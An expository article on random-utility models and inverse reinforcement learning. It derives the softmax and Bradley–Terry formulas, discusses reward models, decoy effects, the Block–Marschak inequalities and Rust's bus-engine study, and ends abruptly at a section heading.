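# Random-utility models of imperfect choice and the inference of preferences from behaviour

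## Inferring what someone wants from choices that look inconsistent

A random-utility model assumes that a person chooses whichever option is worth most to them at that moment, and that each option's worth includes a random part that nobody else can see. The same person can therefore choose differently in situations that look the same from outside. Economists fit these models to records of past choices to estimate preferences. Computer scientists use a close mathematical relative in inverse reinforcement learning, a group of methods that take a record of someone doing a task and compute a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that would explain what the person did.

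Records of people's choices are common. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists workers choosing between job offers, shoppers redeeming coupons, physicians deciding on treatments and pilots flying a helicopter. In each case the log contains the situation, the action and what happened next, but never the reward. The *demonstrator* is the person whose choices are logged, and the *observer* is the economist or learning algorithm that tries to infer the reward.

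Economists infer what people prefer from what they choose, a method called revealed preference that the economist Paul Samuelson put in its modern form in 1938. If someone could have had either tea or coffee and took tea, the observer infers that they like tea at least as much as coffee. With enough such choices, the observer can rank the options and give each a number, called its utility, that is higher for options the person likes more. This works only if the choices are consistent. If a person takes tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, at the same price and from the same counter, they have ranked each at least as high as the other, and the only utilities that fit are equal ones. People often switch like this, including in experiments that offer the same person the same options twice.

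### Choices with later consequences

Tea and coffee make an easy case in another way too, since the whole consequence of the choice arrives with the cup. Most decisions worth studying pay off later. Economists and computer scientists both describe such decisions with a *Markov decision process*, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two literatures, take as the common framework. It has five parts. Consider a person who looks at the kitchen sink every evening:

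- The *states* are the situations that can occur. Here the sink is either empty or full.
- The *actions* are what the person can do. With a full sink they can wash up or leave the dishes. With an empty sink there is nothing to decide.
- The *transitions* are the probabilities of the next state, given the present state and action. Washing up means an empty sink tomorrow, and leaving the dishes means a full one. An empty sink fills up by the next evening with probability ½.
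- The *reward* $r$ scores each action in each state. Washing up scores −1.4, an evening beside dirty dishes scores −1, and an evening with an empty sink scores 0.
- The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward one step later. With $\gamma = 0.8$, tomorrow evening counts for 0.8 of tonight and the evening after for 0.64.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. (Economists usually write β for the discount factor, and machine-learning papers often use β for something else, so γ is the safer letter.)

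To find the best policy one needs two functions. $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from state $s$ onwards by acting as well as possible. $Q(s,a)$ is the same total if the person takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each defines the other:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

For the kitchen, the solution is $V(\text{empty}) = -2$ and $V(\text{full}) = -3$. With a full sink, washing up has a $Q$ of −1.4 + 0.8 × (−2) = −3, and leaving the dishes has one of −1 + 0.8 × (−3) = −3.4. Leaving them is therefore better tonight but 0.4 worse overall. An observer who ignored the later evenings would see this person wash up and wrongly conclude that washing bothers them less than dirty dishes do.

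### Why one lapse rules out every reward

Suppose the log covers 30 evenings with a full sink. The person washed up on 29 of them and left the dishes once. To judge a candidate reward, the observer works out the policy $\pi_r$ that is optimal under it, and multiplies together the probabilities that this policy gives to the recorded actions:

$$L(r) = \prod_t \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Under the rewards above, the optimal policy is to wash up every time. Each of the 29 washes then has probability 1 and the lapse has probability 0, so the product is 0. The product is still 0 if the observer has the penalty for washing wrong and it is 3 rather than 1.4. Leaving the dishes is then optimal, so the lapse has probability 1 and each of the 29 washes has probability 0.

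An optimal agent could produce this log only if the penalty for washing up were exactly 7/3, so that the two actions tied and any mixture of them was optimal. But a tie fits 15 washes out of 30 as well as it fits 29, and the observer would have to conclude that a person who nearly always washes up does not care either way. Setting every reward to zero also makes all actions tie, in any problem. Rawat and Rust note that ties are exceptional and that an optimal policy normally picks a single action in each state.

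Ties aside, then, a single lapse refutes every reward function the observer could propose. Econometricians call this *statistical degeneracy*. More data makes the problem worse, because a longer log is more likely to contain a lapse. Pooling people also makes it worse, since different people in the same recorded state will typically do different things. The standard example in economics is Harold Zurcher, who managed a bus depot in Madison, Wisconsin, and had to decide when to replace the engines. If mileage were all that mattered to him, the optimal policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage. As the blogger Nicholas Decker points out in *Everything I Know About Dynamic Discrete Choice*, the mileage at replacement varied considerably, so no model with a fixed stopping point fits the records.

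Economists explain choices that look inconsistent by supposing that the observer sees only part of what the demonstrator sees. The full state is $(s, \varepsilon)$, where $s$ is recorded in the log and $\varepsilon$ is known only to the demonstrator. $\varepsilon$ contains one number for each action, called the *action shock*, which is added to that action's value. For example, the person may have had a headache on the evening of the lapse. The demonstrator still takes the best action given both parts of the state, but the observer can only assign each action a probability given $s$. If the shocks range widely enough, no action has probability zero. One convenient assumption about the shocks leads to the *softmax* rule, under which an action's probability is proportional to $\exp(v/\sigma)$, where $v$ is the action's value before the shock is added and $\sigma$ is the scale of the shocks.

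Psychologists studied this problem before economists did. Louis Thurstone's 1927 work on comparative judgement dealt with people who give different answers when they compare the same two things twice. Daniel McFadden turned random utility into a practical statistical method in the early 1970s and applied it to how people travel. In 1987 John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, extended McFadden's method to sequences of decisions and applied it to Zurcher's engine replacements.

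In computer science, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Control theorists had studied a version of this problem since Rudolf Kálmán's work of 1964. Optimal behaviour contains no lapses to explain, but too many reward functions fit it. Ng and Russell proposed choosing among them by requiring the demonstrator's behaviour to beat every alternative by a margin. Rawat and Rust recount that Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 to treating the demonstration as clearly better than the alternatives, because real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the recorded features of a situation leave out things the demonstrator cared about. Most later methods instead give every action some probability.

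### Copying the behaviour and learning what the person wants

*Where Do You Think You're Going?*, a paper on inferring people's beliefs from their actions, observes that an inferred reward can help a machine to predict, imitate or assist the demonstrator. A wrong account of the person's lapses does much more damage to assistance, because assistance depends on what the person wants, while prediction and imitation concern what the person does.

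Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it imitates, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as a driver's speed and distance from other cars. A policy that accumulates the same discounted total of each feature as the expert then earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. Another approach is to train a model to map states directly to actions without inferring a reward. This does not require assuming that the demonstrator's actions were good, but the resulting policy will reproduce the demonstrator's lapses.

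Sometimes the aim is to learn the reward itself. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir call this task preference elicitation and treat it separately from learning a policy from an expert. Rawat and Rust give an example from tax policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data show almost nothing about how Danes would behave under a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences over owning and trading cars, then computed what would happen under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The claim that people would be better off is about their preferences, so a model that only summarised Danish car purchases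 could not support it.

In the kitchen example, what an observer can infer about the person's preferences depends on what the observer assumes about noise. Suppose the person washes up on three full-sink evenings out of four. One observer treats the lapses as slips: the person always means to take the better action but fails a quarter of the time, however much is at stake, and without planning for these failures. This observer can infer only that washing up is the better action, which is true for any washing cost below 7/3. Another observer assumes that on some evenings something made leaving the dishes worth more, and that these shocks have a particular typical size. The lapse rate then measures how much better washing up is on an ordinary evening, and only one washing cost fits. Both observers predict that the person will wash up tomorrow with probability ¾, but they disagree about how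 much the person minds washing up, and therefore about how much the person would pay for a dishwasher. Observing more evenings at the same sink would not resolve this disagreement.

Errors in the assumed noise and in the inferred reward can cancel out, so that a model predicts choices well despite both. This does no harm if the aim is to imitate the demonstrator, as long as the predictions hold up on choices held back from the log and the circumstances stay the same. But testing predictions this way can't show whether the inferred reward is correct, because the log contains no rewards to compare it with.

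### Route preferences in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues at Google inferred route preferences from trips that people made with navigation switched on (*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, 2023). The states in their model are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are turns from one segment to the next. Rawat and Rust describe the work as, to their knowledge, the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning in a real-world setting, with 360 million reward parameters and 110 million trips. They put the improvement in route quality at 16–24%. The baseline routes minimise predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for such things as U-turns and unpaved roads.

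The gain in route quality was 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds. The car figure is global, but the two-wheeler data do not cover the whole world. Both gains are relative. In the global driving model, the recommended route exactly matched the driven one on 49.6% of test trips, up from 42.8%. "Route quality" here means agreement with the routes drivers took, and nobody asked them which routes they would have preferred.

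Barnes and colleagues had a practical reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. A policy needs separate entries for every destination, because the correct turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. A reward is attached to each road segment, so Google can compute it once, store it, and use an ordinary route-search algorithm to find the best path to any destination.

The largest version of the model has a separate adjustable reward for every road segment, and these rewards can reflect errors in the map data as well as drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private property because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so training gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the mistaken penalty. This is the right correction for recommending routes, but it would be wrong to infer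 from it that people in Nottingham like driving through that gate.

Engineers could find this error by checking the map against the road. Errors about why people drive as they do are harder to find. Before training, Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor GPS signal or unusual length. This filtering involves a judgement about which choices to count as noise, and it removes the trip of a driver who circled back to look at the view along with the trips of drivers who were lost. Barnes and colleagues accept that, even after filtering, the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what its users want.

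## The random-utility model of a single choice

When a choice has no later consequences, the value of an option is just its immediate reward, or utility, $u$. Suppose a commuter takes the train to work on 88% of days and the car on the other 12%. As far as the observer can see, every morning is the same, with the same fare, timetable and traffic. In a random-utility model, the value of option $j$ on a particular morning is

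$$U_j = u_j + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $u_j$ stays the same from day to day and the action shock $\varepsilon_j$ does not. The commuter takes the option with the larger total, and the observer knows only the distribution of the shocks, meaning how often each combination of them occurs. Option $i$ wins on the mornings when no other option's shock makes up for its lower utility, and this happens with probability

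$$P_i = \Pr\left[\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i < u_i - u_j \ \text{ for every } j \neq i\right].$$

The formula is the same whether $\varepsilon$ is a change in what the commuter wants or the commuter's mistake about what they want. To calculate a number from the formula, the observer has to assume a distribution for the shocks.

### From handwriting samples to travel

The model began as a way to measure perception. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), considered people who say which of two weights is heavier, or which of two handwriting samples is better. He supposed that each sample makes an impression that fluctuates around a usual level, and that the judge picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. He gave the impressions a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the impressions are independent and all have standard deviation $\tau$, the difference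 between two of them has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$, and

$$P_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\tau}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable falls less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. Statisticians call this the *probit* model. To apply it to the commuter, the observer looks up the $z$ that corresponds to 88%, which is 1.175, and multiplies by $\sqrt{2}$. The train is then better than the car by $1.66\,\tau$.

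In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce started from the probabilities themselves. His axiom, independence from irrelevant alternatives, holds that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If a new bus takes a tenth of the commuter's mornings, the train and the car must share the rest in the old proportion of 22 to 3, which gives 79.2% and 10.8%. (This goes wrong when the new option is a near-duplicate of an old one.) Luce's axiom implies that each option has a positive number $v$ attached to it, and that the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total:

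$$P_i = \frac{v_i}{\sum_k v_k}.$$

Luce's rule contains no shocks, but Henry Block and Jacob Marschak proved in 1960 that some random-utility model always reproduces it. McFadden recounts in his survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) that their proof did not construct the shocks, and that A. Marley later found a simpler proof that did. McFadden then showed that if the shocks are independent and share one distribution, and there are three or more options, only one family of distributions leads to Luce's rule. With two options, there are other ways to get the same probabilities. He and many later economists called this family the Weibull distribution, but that name now usually refers to a different distribution, and most people call this one the *Gumbel* or type I extreme-value distribution.

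McFadden came to the problem through Phoebe Cottingham's work on how highway routes are selected, and in 1965 he wrote a computer program to fit the model. His work also connected Luce's rule to ordinary economics, so an economist could use a simple formula for the probabilities and still maintain that everyone in the data chose what they most preferred.

### Deriving the softmax rule

A Gumbel shock with scale $\sigma$ falls below $x$ with probability $F(x)$ and has density $f(x)$, where

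$$F(x) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-x/\sigma}\right), \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,e^{-x/\sigma}\exp\!\left(-e^{-x/\sigma}\right).$$

The curve has a longer tail towards large positive shocks, and its standard deviation is about $1.28\,\sigma$. Its mean is above zero, but this doesn't affect the choice because every option's shock has the same mean.

Suppose for a moment that option $i$'s own shock is exactly $x$. The person chooses $i$ if every other shock $\varepsilon_j$ is below $x + u_i - u_j$. The shocks are independent, so the probability of this is a product:

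$$\prod_{j \neq i} F(x + u_i - u_j) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-x/\sigma}\sum_{j\neq i} e^{(u_j - u_i)/\sigma}\right).$$

The observer does not see $x$ and has to average over its possible values, weighting each by its density:

$$P_i = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{\sigma}\,e^{-x/\sigma}\,\exp\!\left(-A_i\,e^{-x/\sigma}\right)dx, \qquad A_i = \sum_{j} e^{(u_j-u_i)/\sigma}.$$

The sum in $A_i$ now includes $j = i$. That term equals 1, and it comes from the density of $i$'s own shock. Substituting $t = e^{-x/\sigma}$ turns the integral into an elementary one:

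$$P_i = \int_0^\infty e^{-A_i t}\,dt = \frac{1}{A_i} = \frac{e^{u_i/\sigma}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\sigma}}.$$

This is the softmax rule, which economists call multinomial logit. It is Luce's rule with $v_i = e^{u_i/\sigma}$. Dividing the probabilities of two options and taking the logarithm leaves

$$\log\frac{P_i}{P_j} = \frac{u_i - u_j}{\sigma}.$$

For the commuter, $\log(0.88/0.12)$ is 1.99, or about 2, which means that the train is better than the car by $2\sigma$.

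Heckman (2023), in *Conditional Logit Models*, a set of lecture notes, points out two convenient properties of these shocks. The difference between two of them has a logistic distribution, whose S-shaped curve gives the two-option probabilities directly. And the value of the best option, $\max_j (u_j + \varepsilon_j)$, again has a Gumbel distribution, with the same scale and with its location shifted to

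$$\sigma \log \sum_j e^{u_j/\sigma}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 1, the train has utility 2 and the car has utility 0, this comes to 2.13. With only the train available, it would be 2. Owning a car therefore adds an average of 0.13 a day to the utility of this commuter, who rarely drives, because the car is the better choice on some mornings. The same expression gives the average value of a choice that the person has yet to make, which makes the Gumbel distribution useful when one decision leads to another.

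Normal shocks have no such shortcut. With three options, the probit probabilities already require numerical integration, and McFadden reported in 1976 that the calculation was easy for three options, demanding for four or five and impractical beyond that. Simulation has since made larger problems manageable. Logit was also easy to fit. If utility is a weighted sum of features such as fare and travel time, the logarithm of the likelihood is strictly concave in the weights, so it has a single peak that a hill-climbing program will find from any starting point. Economists adopted Gumbel shocks largely for this kind of convenience, and few had evidence that people's unrecorded reasons follow that distribution.

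### The same formula in language-model training

With two options the softmax rule reduces to

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_1-u_2)/\sigma}}.$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Developers of language models use it to learn from human judgements. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then train a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer a score $r$, by minimising the average of

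$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

over all the comparisons. This amounts to maximising the likelihood of the judgements under the Bradley–Terry model with $\sigma = 1$. If people preferred one answer to another in 88 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting scores for the two answers differ by about 2.

Those 100 comparisons may come from 100 different people, which affects what the score gap of 2 means. McFadden notes that one person who draws new utilities each time and chooses the best option is formally equivalent to a series of people, drawn at random from a population whose members have fixed but different utilities, who each choose once. An 88% share could come from 100 people who all mildly prefer the same answer but waver, or from 88 who are certain it is better and 12 who are certain it is worse. The score gap is 2 in both cases, even though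 the divided population has no shared preference.

### Zero, unit and shape

Adding 5 to the utilities of both the train and the car, or multiplying every utility and every shock by 3, changes none of the commuter's choices. The observer therefore has to choose a zero and a unit before writing down any utilities. Thurstone took one specimen's value as the zero and the spread of its impressions as the unit. Econometricians usually give one option a utility of 0 and set $\sigma$ to 1. If the car's utility is 0, the commuter takes the train on 88% of days whether the train's utility is 2 and $\sigma = 1$ or the train's utility is 4 and $\sigma = 2$.

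These conventions are harmless when describing one person in one setting, but they cause problems when an observer compares people. Suppose a colleague takes the train on 73% of days, which gives log-odds of about 1. The colleague may prefer the train half as strongly as the commuter does, or just as strongly but with shocks twice as large. Setting $\sigma = 1$ for both people assumes that the colleague cares less about the difference, and more data on the same choice could not test that assumption. Reward models have a similar problem because people only compare answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine whether a score of 3 on one prompt is better than a score of 2 on another.

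The shape of the shock distribution is different, because it affects conclusions that do not depend on the unit. Suppose that on days when the car is at the garage, the commuter chooses between the train and the bus, and takes the train 99% of the time. An observer might ask how the gap between train and bus compares with the gap between train and car. This is a ratio, so changing $\sigma$ leaves it alone. McFadden lists four distributions that researchers had used for the difference between two shocks, and they give very different ratios:

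| Distribution of the difference between two shocks | Train–bus gap divided by train–car gap | Predicted share of car over bus |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.3 | 61% |
| Normal (probit) | 2.0 | 88% |
| Logistic (softmax) | 2.3 | 93% |
| Cauchy | 12.6 | 99% |

A Cauchy distribution has heavy tails, so huge shocks are fairly common and an option has to be far better to win 99% of the time. Under a uniform distribution, shocks have a maximum size, and an option only slightly better than the 88% one reaches 99%. Choice frequencies give the order of the options under all four assumptions, but the inferred strength of the preferences also depends on the assumed curve.

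The last column of the table could be used to test the distributions. The gap between car and bus is the difference between the other two gaps, and each distribution gives a different prediction from it for days when the train isn't running. Thurstone proposed a check of this kind. He argued that only one form of distribution could place a whole series of specimens consistently on one scale, and he said that a rectangular (uniform) distribution leads to gross discrepancies with experimental data. For the normal distribution he claimed only close agreement with the data. He had no proof that it fitted best, and he thought such a proof would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement.

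Separating the two most popular curves this way requires telling 88% from 93%, and an observer would need well over a hundred car-or-bus mornings to do that with any confidence. The test also assumes that the shocks have the same spread for every pair of options. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, gives an example with three specimens whose impressions vary by different amounts. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B just as often, yet the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. An observer who can adjust the spread of each option's shocks separately can make several curves fit the same few comparisons.

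Variation in the options helps more. Suppose the train fare goes up by £3 a day and the commuter now takes the train exactly half the time. The train's advantage before the increase was therefore worth £3 a day, whatever the shape of the distribution, provided that the shocks favour each option equally often, that they don't depend on the fare, and that each extra pound matters as much as the last. Charles Manski's *maximum score* method of 1975 applies this idea to many features at once. It finds the weights on fare, travel time and so on that give the chosen option the higher utility in as many cases as possible. As McFadden notes, the method works without a specific assumption about the distribution, but it uses the data less efficiently. It recovers only relative weights, such as how much fare a person would pay to save ten minutes. An observer who always sees the same train and the same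 car cannot use it, and has to get the size of the utility gap from the assumed shocks.

### What every random-utility model rules out

Some predictions hold for any distribution of shocks, even if the shocks are correlated. The simplest is *regularity*: adding an option to the menu can never raise the probability of choosing one that was already there. Whenever the train is the best of train, car and bus, it is also the best of train and car, so adding the bus cannot make the commuter take the train on a morning when they would otherwise have driven. If the train's share is 88% without the bus, it can be at most 88% with the bus. The argument assumes that adding the bus does not change the utilities or the shocks of the other two options.

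Regularity is necessary for a random-utility model but does not guarantee one. Saito's *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models* (2019) sets out the complete conditions. With a finite number of options, only the order in which each morning's utilities rank the options affects the choice. A random-utility model therefore amounts to a probability for each possible ranking. Train, car and bus can be ranked in six ways, so the observed choices fit a random-utility model exactly when some set of six probabilities reproduces them.

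Write $\rho(E, x)$ for the probability of choosing $x$ from a menu $E$. For each menu $D$ that contains $x$, Block and Marschak defined

$$K(D, x) = \sum_{E \supseteq D} (-1)^{|E| - |D|}\, \rho(E, x),$$

where the sum runs over $D$ and every larger menu that includes it, and the sign alternates as the menus grow. If a random-utility model generated the choices, $K(D,x)$ is the probability that $x$ is the best option in $D$ and that every option outside $D$ is better than $x$. A probability cannot be negative, so $K(D,x) \geq 0$ for every menu and option. These are the *Block–Marschak inequalities*.

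Suppose the commuter takes the train 88% of the time when the alternative is the car, 90% when it is the bus, and 80% when both are available. For the menu of train and car,

$$K = 0.88 - 0.80 = 0.08,$$

which is the probability that the bus is best, the train second and the car last. Requiring this number to be non-negative is just regularity. For the menu that contains only the train,

$$K = 1 - 0.88 - 0.90 + 0.80 = 0.02,$$

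which is the probability that the train comes last. Now suppose that the train's share of the three-way choice were 75%. Regularity would still hold, because 75% is below both 88% and 90%. But this last value of $K$ would be −0.03, and no random-utility model could fit. The car beats the train on 12% of mornings and the bus beats it on 10%, so at least one of them can beat it on at most 22%. The train has to keep at least 78%.

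In 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if all the Block–Marschak inequalities hold, some random-utility model reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik, unaware of his result, proved it again for economists in 1986. The inequalities are therefore exactly what a random-utility model with unspecified shocks implies about behaviour. The theorem also confirms that such a model implies little about strength of preference. If the inequalities hold, the observer knows that some distribution over rankings fits the data, but a ranking records only which option is better.

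Applying the full set of inequalities requires choice probabilities for every possible menu. There are 12 inequalities for three options and 5,120 for ten. McClellon observes that they are hard to interpret for all but the smallest sets of options. In the early 1970s, McFadden and Marcel Richter devised a different test that also works on incomplete data. For any list of choices, the probabilities must not add up to more than the maximum number of those choices that one person with a fixed ranking could make. Take the choices of train over car, car over bus and bus over train. A person with a fixed ranking can make at most two of them, because all three together would form a cycle. If the observed frequencies are 0.88, 0.70 and 0.60, they add up to 2.18, which is more than 2, so no random-utility model fits.

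### Decoys

Regularity looks hard to violate. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, note that an earlier experiment with gambles had found it to hold, and that Luce wrote as late as 1977 that it was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. One hypothetical exception is a diner who refuses on principle to order the most expensive dish but may order the second most expensive. A restaurant can then sell more of its most expensive dish by adding one with a higher price. Here the menu changes what each dish means to the diner, which the model rules out.

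Huber and colleagues looked for violations in more ordinary choices. They asked 153 business students to choose a car, a restaurant, a beer, a lottery, a camera film and a television set. Each product had two attributes. In the beer example, the *target* cost 80 cents less than the *competitor*, which scored 20 points higher for quality. Some students also saw a *decoy*, which was worse than the target on one attribute and no better on the other, but still better than the competitor on one attribute. A sensible shopper would never choose the decoy, and the students avoided it in 98% of the repeated choices.

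The decoy nevertheless drew people towards the target. One car's share rose from 44% to 66% when a different group of students saw it alongside a decoy. This violates the Block–Marschak inequalities, because a random-utility model could match these shares only by giving the ranking "decoy best, then this car, then the other" a probability of −22%. The change was much smaller when the same people chose twice. Ninety-three students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, and the target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. In 63% of the 109 switches between target and competitor, the student chose the target when the decoy was present and the competitor when it was absent. This was significant at the 5% level, but only at the 10% level when Huber and colleagues counted choices of the decoy against the target. They suggested that students had remembered and repeated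 their earlier choices.

A change from 44% to 66% would be a serious problem for anyone inferring utilities. Using the softmax rule, an observer who saw only the two-car menu would conclude that this car was worse than its rival by $0.24\,\sigma$, while one who saw the menu with the decoy would conclude that it was better by $0.66\,\sigma$. No other shock distribution would reconcile the two conclusions, because the violation does not depend on the distribution.

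Later experiments give reason to doubt that decoys matter this much outside the laboratory. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce the effect across 23 classes of product. They obtained 11 reliable effects, fewer than they expected given the statistical power of their studies. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions substantially weakened the effect. In the same year Shane Frederick and colleagues argued that it appears only when people see the attributes as numbers. One of their decoys, a photograph of a bruised orange, did not make people more likely to choose the good orange. In 2021 Trendl and colleagues tested choices between films, identified by their titles, and found an effect of precisely zero. Rath et al., in *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy*, reply that some of these failures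 may have used decoys that were not worse than the target, or were worse than the other options too. This is a reasonable worry about films, because viewers disagree about which are worse, but it is also a reason to expect few clean decoys in everyday life.

The effect exists in some settings. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a robust decoy effect across conditions when people chose between apartments described by numbers or by graphs. In a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect the data, which makes it harder to publish only the successes. The strength of the effect depended on whether people saw numbers or graphs, and on the order of the apartments on the page. Arranging the information by apartment or by attribute made no difference, although earlier work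 had suggested it would.

These experiments suggest that regularity is a fair working assumption for familiar options that people judge as wholes, but a risky one for options described by lists of specifications, such as apartments or electronics on a shopping site. An observer can test regularity only by seeing the same kind of person choose from menus of different lengths. The commuter's log can't test it because the log has only one menu, and any set of choice frequencies from a single menu fits some random-utility model.

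## Sequential decisions with unobserved action shocks

Harold Zurcher decided when to replace the engines in a fleet of buses. Unlike the commuter's choice, which has no effect on the next morning, his decisions affected later ones, because an engine he kept in March was older in April. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied these decisions with maintenance records that Zurcher supplied for 162 buses. The records ran from December 1974 to May 1985 and gave the mileage of each bus every month. Zurcher replaced 124 engines in that time. On average they had run for over five years and 200,000 miles, but one had run only 82,400 miles and another 387,300.

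Each month, for each bus, Zurcher could keep the engine or replace it. Let $s$ be the mileage since the last replacement. Running the bus for a month costs $c(s)$, which covers fuel, maintenance, insurance and the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. A replacement costs a fixed amount $R$ and sets the mileage back to zero. The rewards are therefore

$$r(s, \text{keep}) = -c(s), \qquad r(s, \text{replace}) = -R - c(0).$$

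Rust considered working out the optimal rule from mileage alone and then adding a random error. He rejected this as internally inconsistent, because it assumes that Zurcher optimises and then that he randomly departs from the optimum. If Zurcher knew things that the records left out, he would have used them and expected to learn more such things in later months. The shocks therefore belong inside the decision problem. In Rust's examples, a large negative shock to keeping the engine could be a failed component, a positive one could be a driver's report that the bus was running smoothly, and a negative shock to replacing the engine could mean that every service bay was full.

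### Three assumptions about the shocks

Rust first assumes that shocks add to the reward, so that action $a$ in state $s$ yields $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. Each month's decision then has the same form as the commuter's, with long-run values in place of utilities.

He also assumed that shocks are independent over time given the observed state, or *conditional independence*:

$$p(s', \varepsilon' \mid s, \varepsilon, a) = g(\varepsilon' \mid s')\; p(s' \mid s, a).$$

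Under this assumption, today's shocks do not help to predict tomorrow's once tomorrow's recorded state is known, and they affect that state only through the action. Rust admitted that the assumption is strong. It would fail if an engine ran badly for months without this showing in its mileage, or if Zurcher put the smoothest-running buses on the longest routes.

Under conditional independence, the expected future value of an action depends only on $s$ and $a$. Rust divided mileage into 90 bands of 5,000 miles, so he needed values for only 90 states. Without this assumption, he would have needed a value for every combination of mileage and shocks, and the shocks vary continuously. The likelihood of the records also splits into a part for mileage and a part for choices, so he could estimate how quickly buses accumulate miles before he estimated Zurcher's costs.

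Finally, Rust assumed that the shocks to different actions are independent Gumbel variables with the same scale $\sigma$ and mean zero. (The Gumbel distribution in the previous section has mean $0.577\,\sigma$, so this subtracts that constant from every shock.) Gumbel shocks give exact formulas, which save even more work here than in a single choice because the observer must evaluate them in every state for every candidate reward.

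### The soft Bellman equation

A demonstrator who has seen the shocks in state $s$ takes the action with the largest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Here $V(s')$ is the average value of being in state $s'$, taken before the shocks there are known. Because of conditional independence, this average depends on $s'$ alone. The best of several options with Gumbel shocks has an average value given by the log-sum formula from the previous section, so

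$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \big(Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)\big)\Big] = \sigma \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}.$$

These two equations make up the *soft Bellman equation*, and $V$ is the *soft value*. The ordinary Bellman equation has $\max_a Q(s,a)$ in place of the log-sum. The log-sum is larger than this maximum, for the same reason that the commuter gained from owning a car, and it approaches the maximum as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

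If $\gamma < 1$, the equation has exactly one solution, and a computer can find it by repeated substitution. It starts from any guess for $V$, computes $Q$ from that guess, computes a new $V$ from $Q$, and repeats until $V$ barely changes. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

The probability of each action follows from the same derivation as the softmax rule for a single choice:

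$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}} = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\sigma}.$$

To separate the observed rewards from the shocks, the observer needs one more quantity, the average shock to an action on the occasions when the demonstrator chooses it. All the shocks have mean zero overall, but people tend to choose an action when its shock is favourable. The integral that gave the softmax rule also gives this average. Stopping it at the point where the total value of action $a$ reaches some level $m$ leaves

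$$\Pr\big[a \text{ is best and its total value is at most } m\big] = \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(-\sum_j e^{(Q(s,j) - m)/\sigma}\Big).$$

The last factor is the same for every $a$. (Centring the shocks on zero shifts $m$ by a constant and has no other effect.) The total value of the chosen action therefore has the same distribution whichever action it is, and its average is always $V(s)$. This means that $Q(s,a)$ plus the average shock equals $V(s)$, so

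$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon(a) \mid a \text{ chosen in } s\big] = V(s) - Q(s,a) = -\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

An action that the demonstrator takes half the time has an average shock of $0.69\,\sigma$ when chosen, and one that they take 1% of the time has an average shock of $4.6\,\sigma$. Averaging these shocks over all the actions, weighted by how often each is taken, gives $\sigma$ times the entropy of the policy, a standard measure of its randomness. Maximum-entropy methods in machine learning add this entropy term to the reward directly.

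### A worn machine

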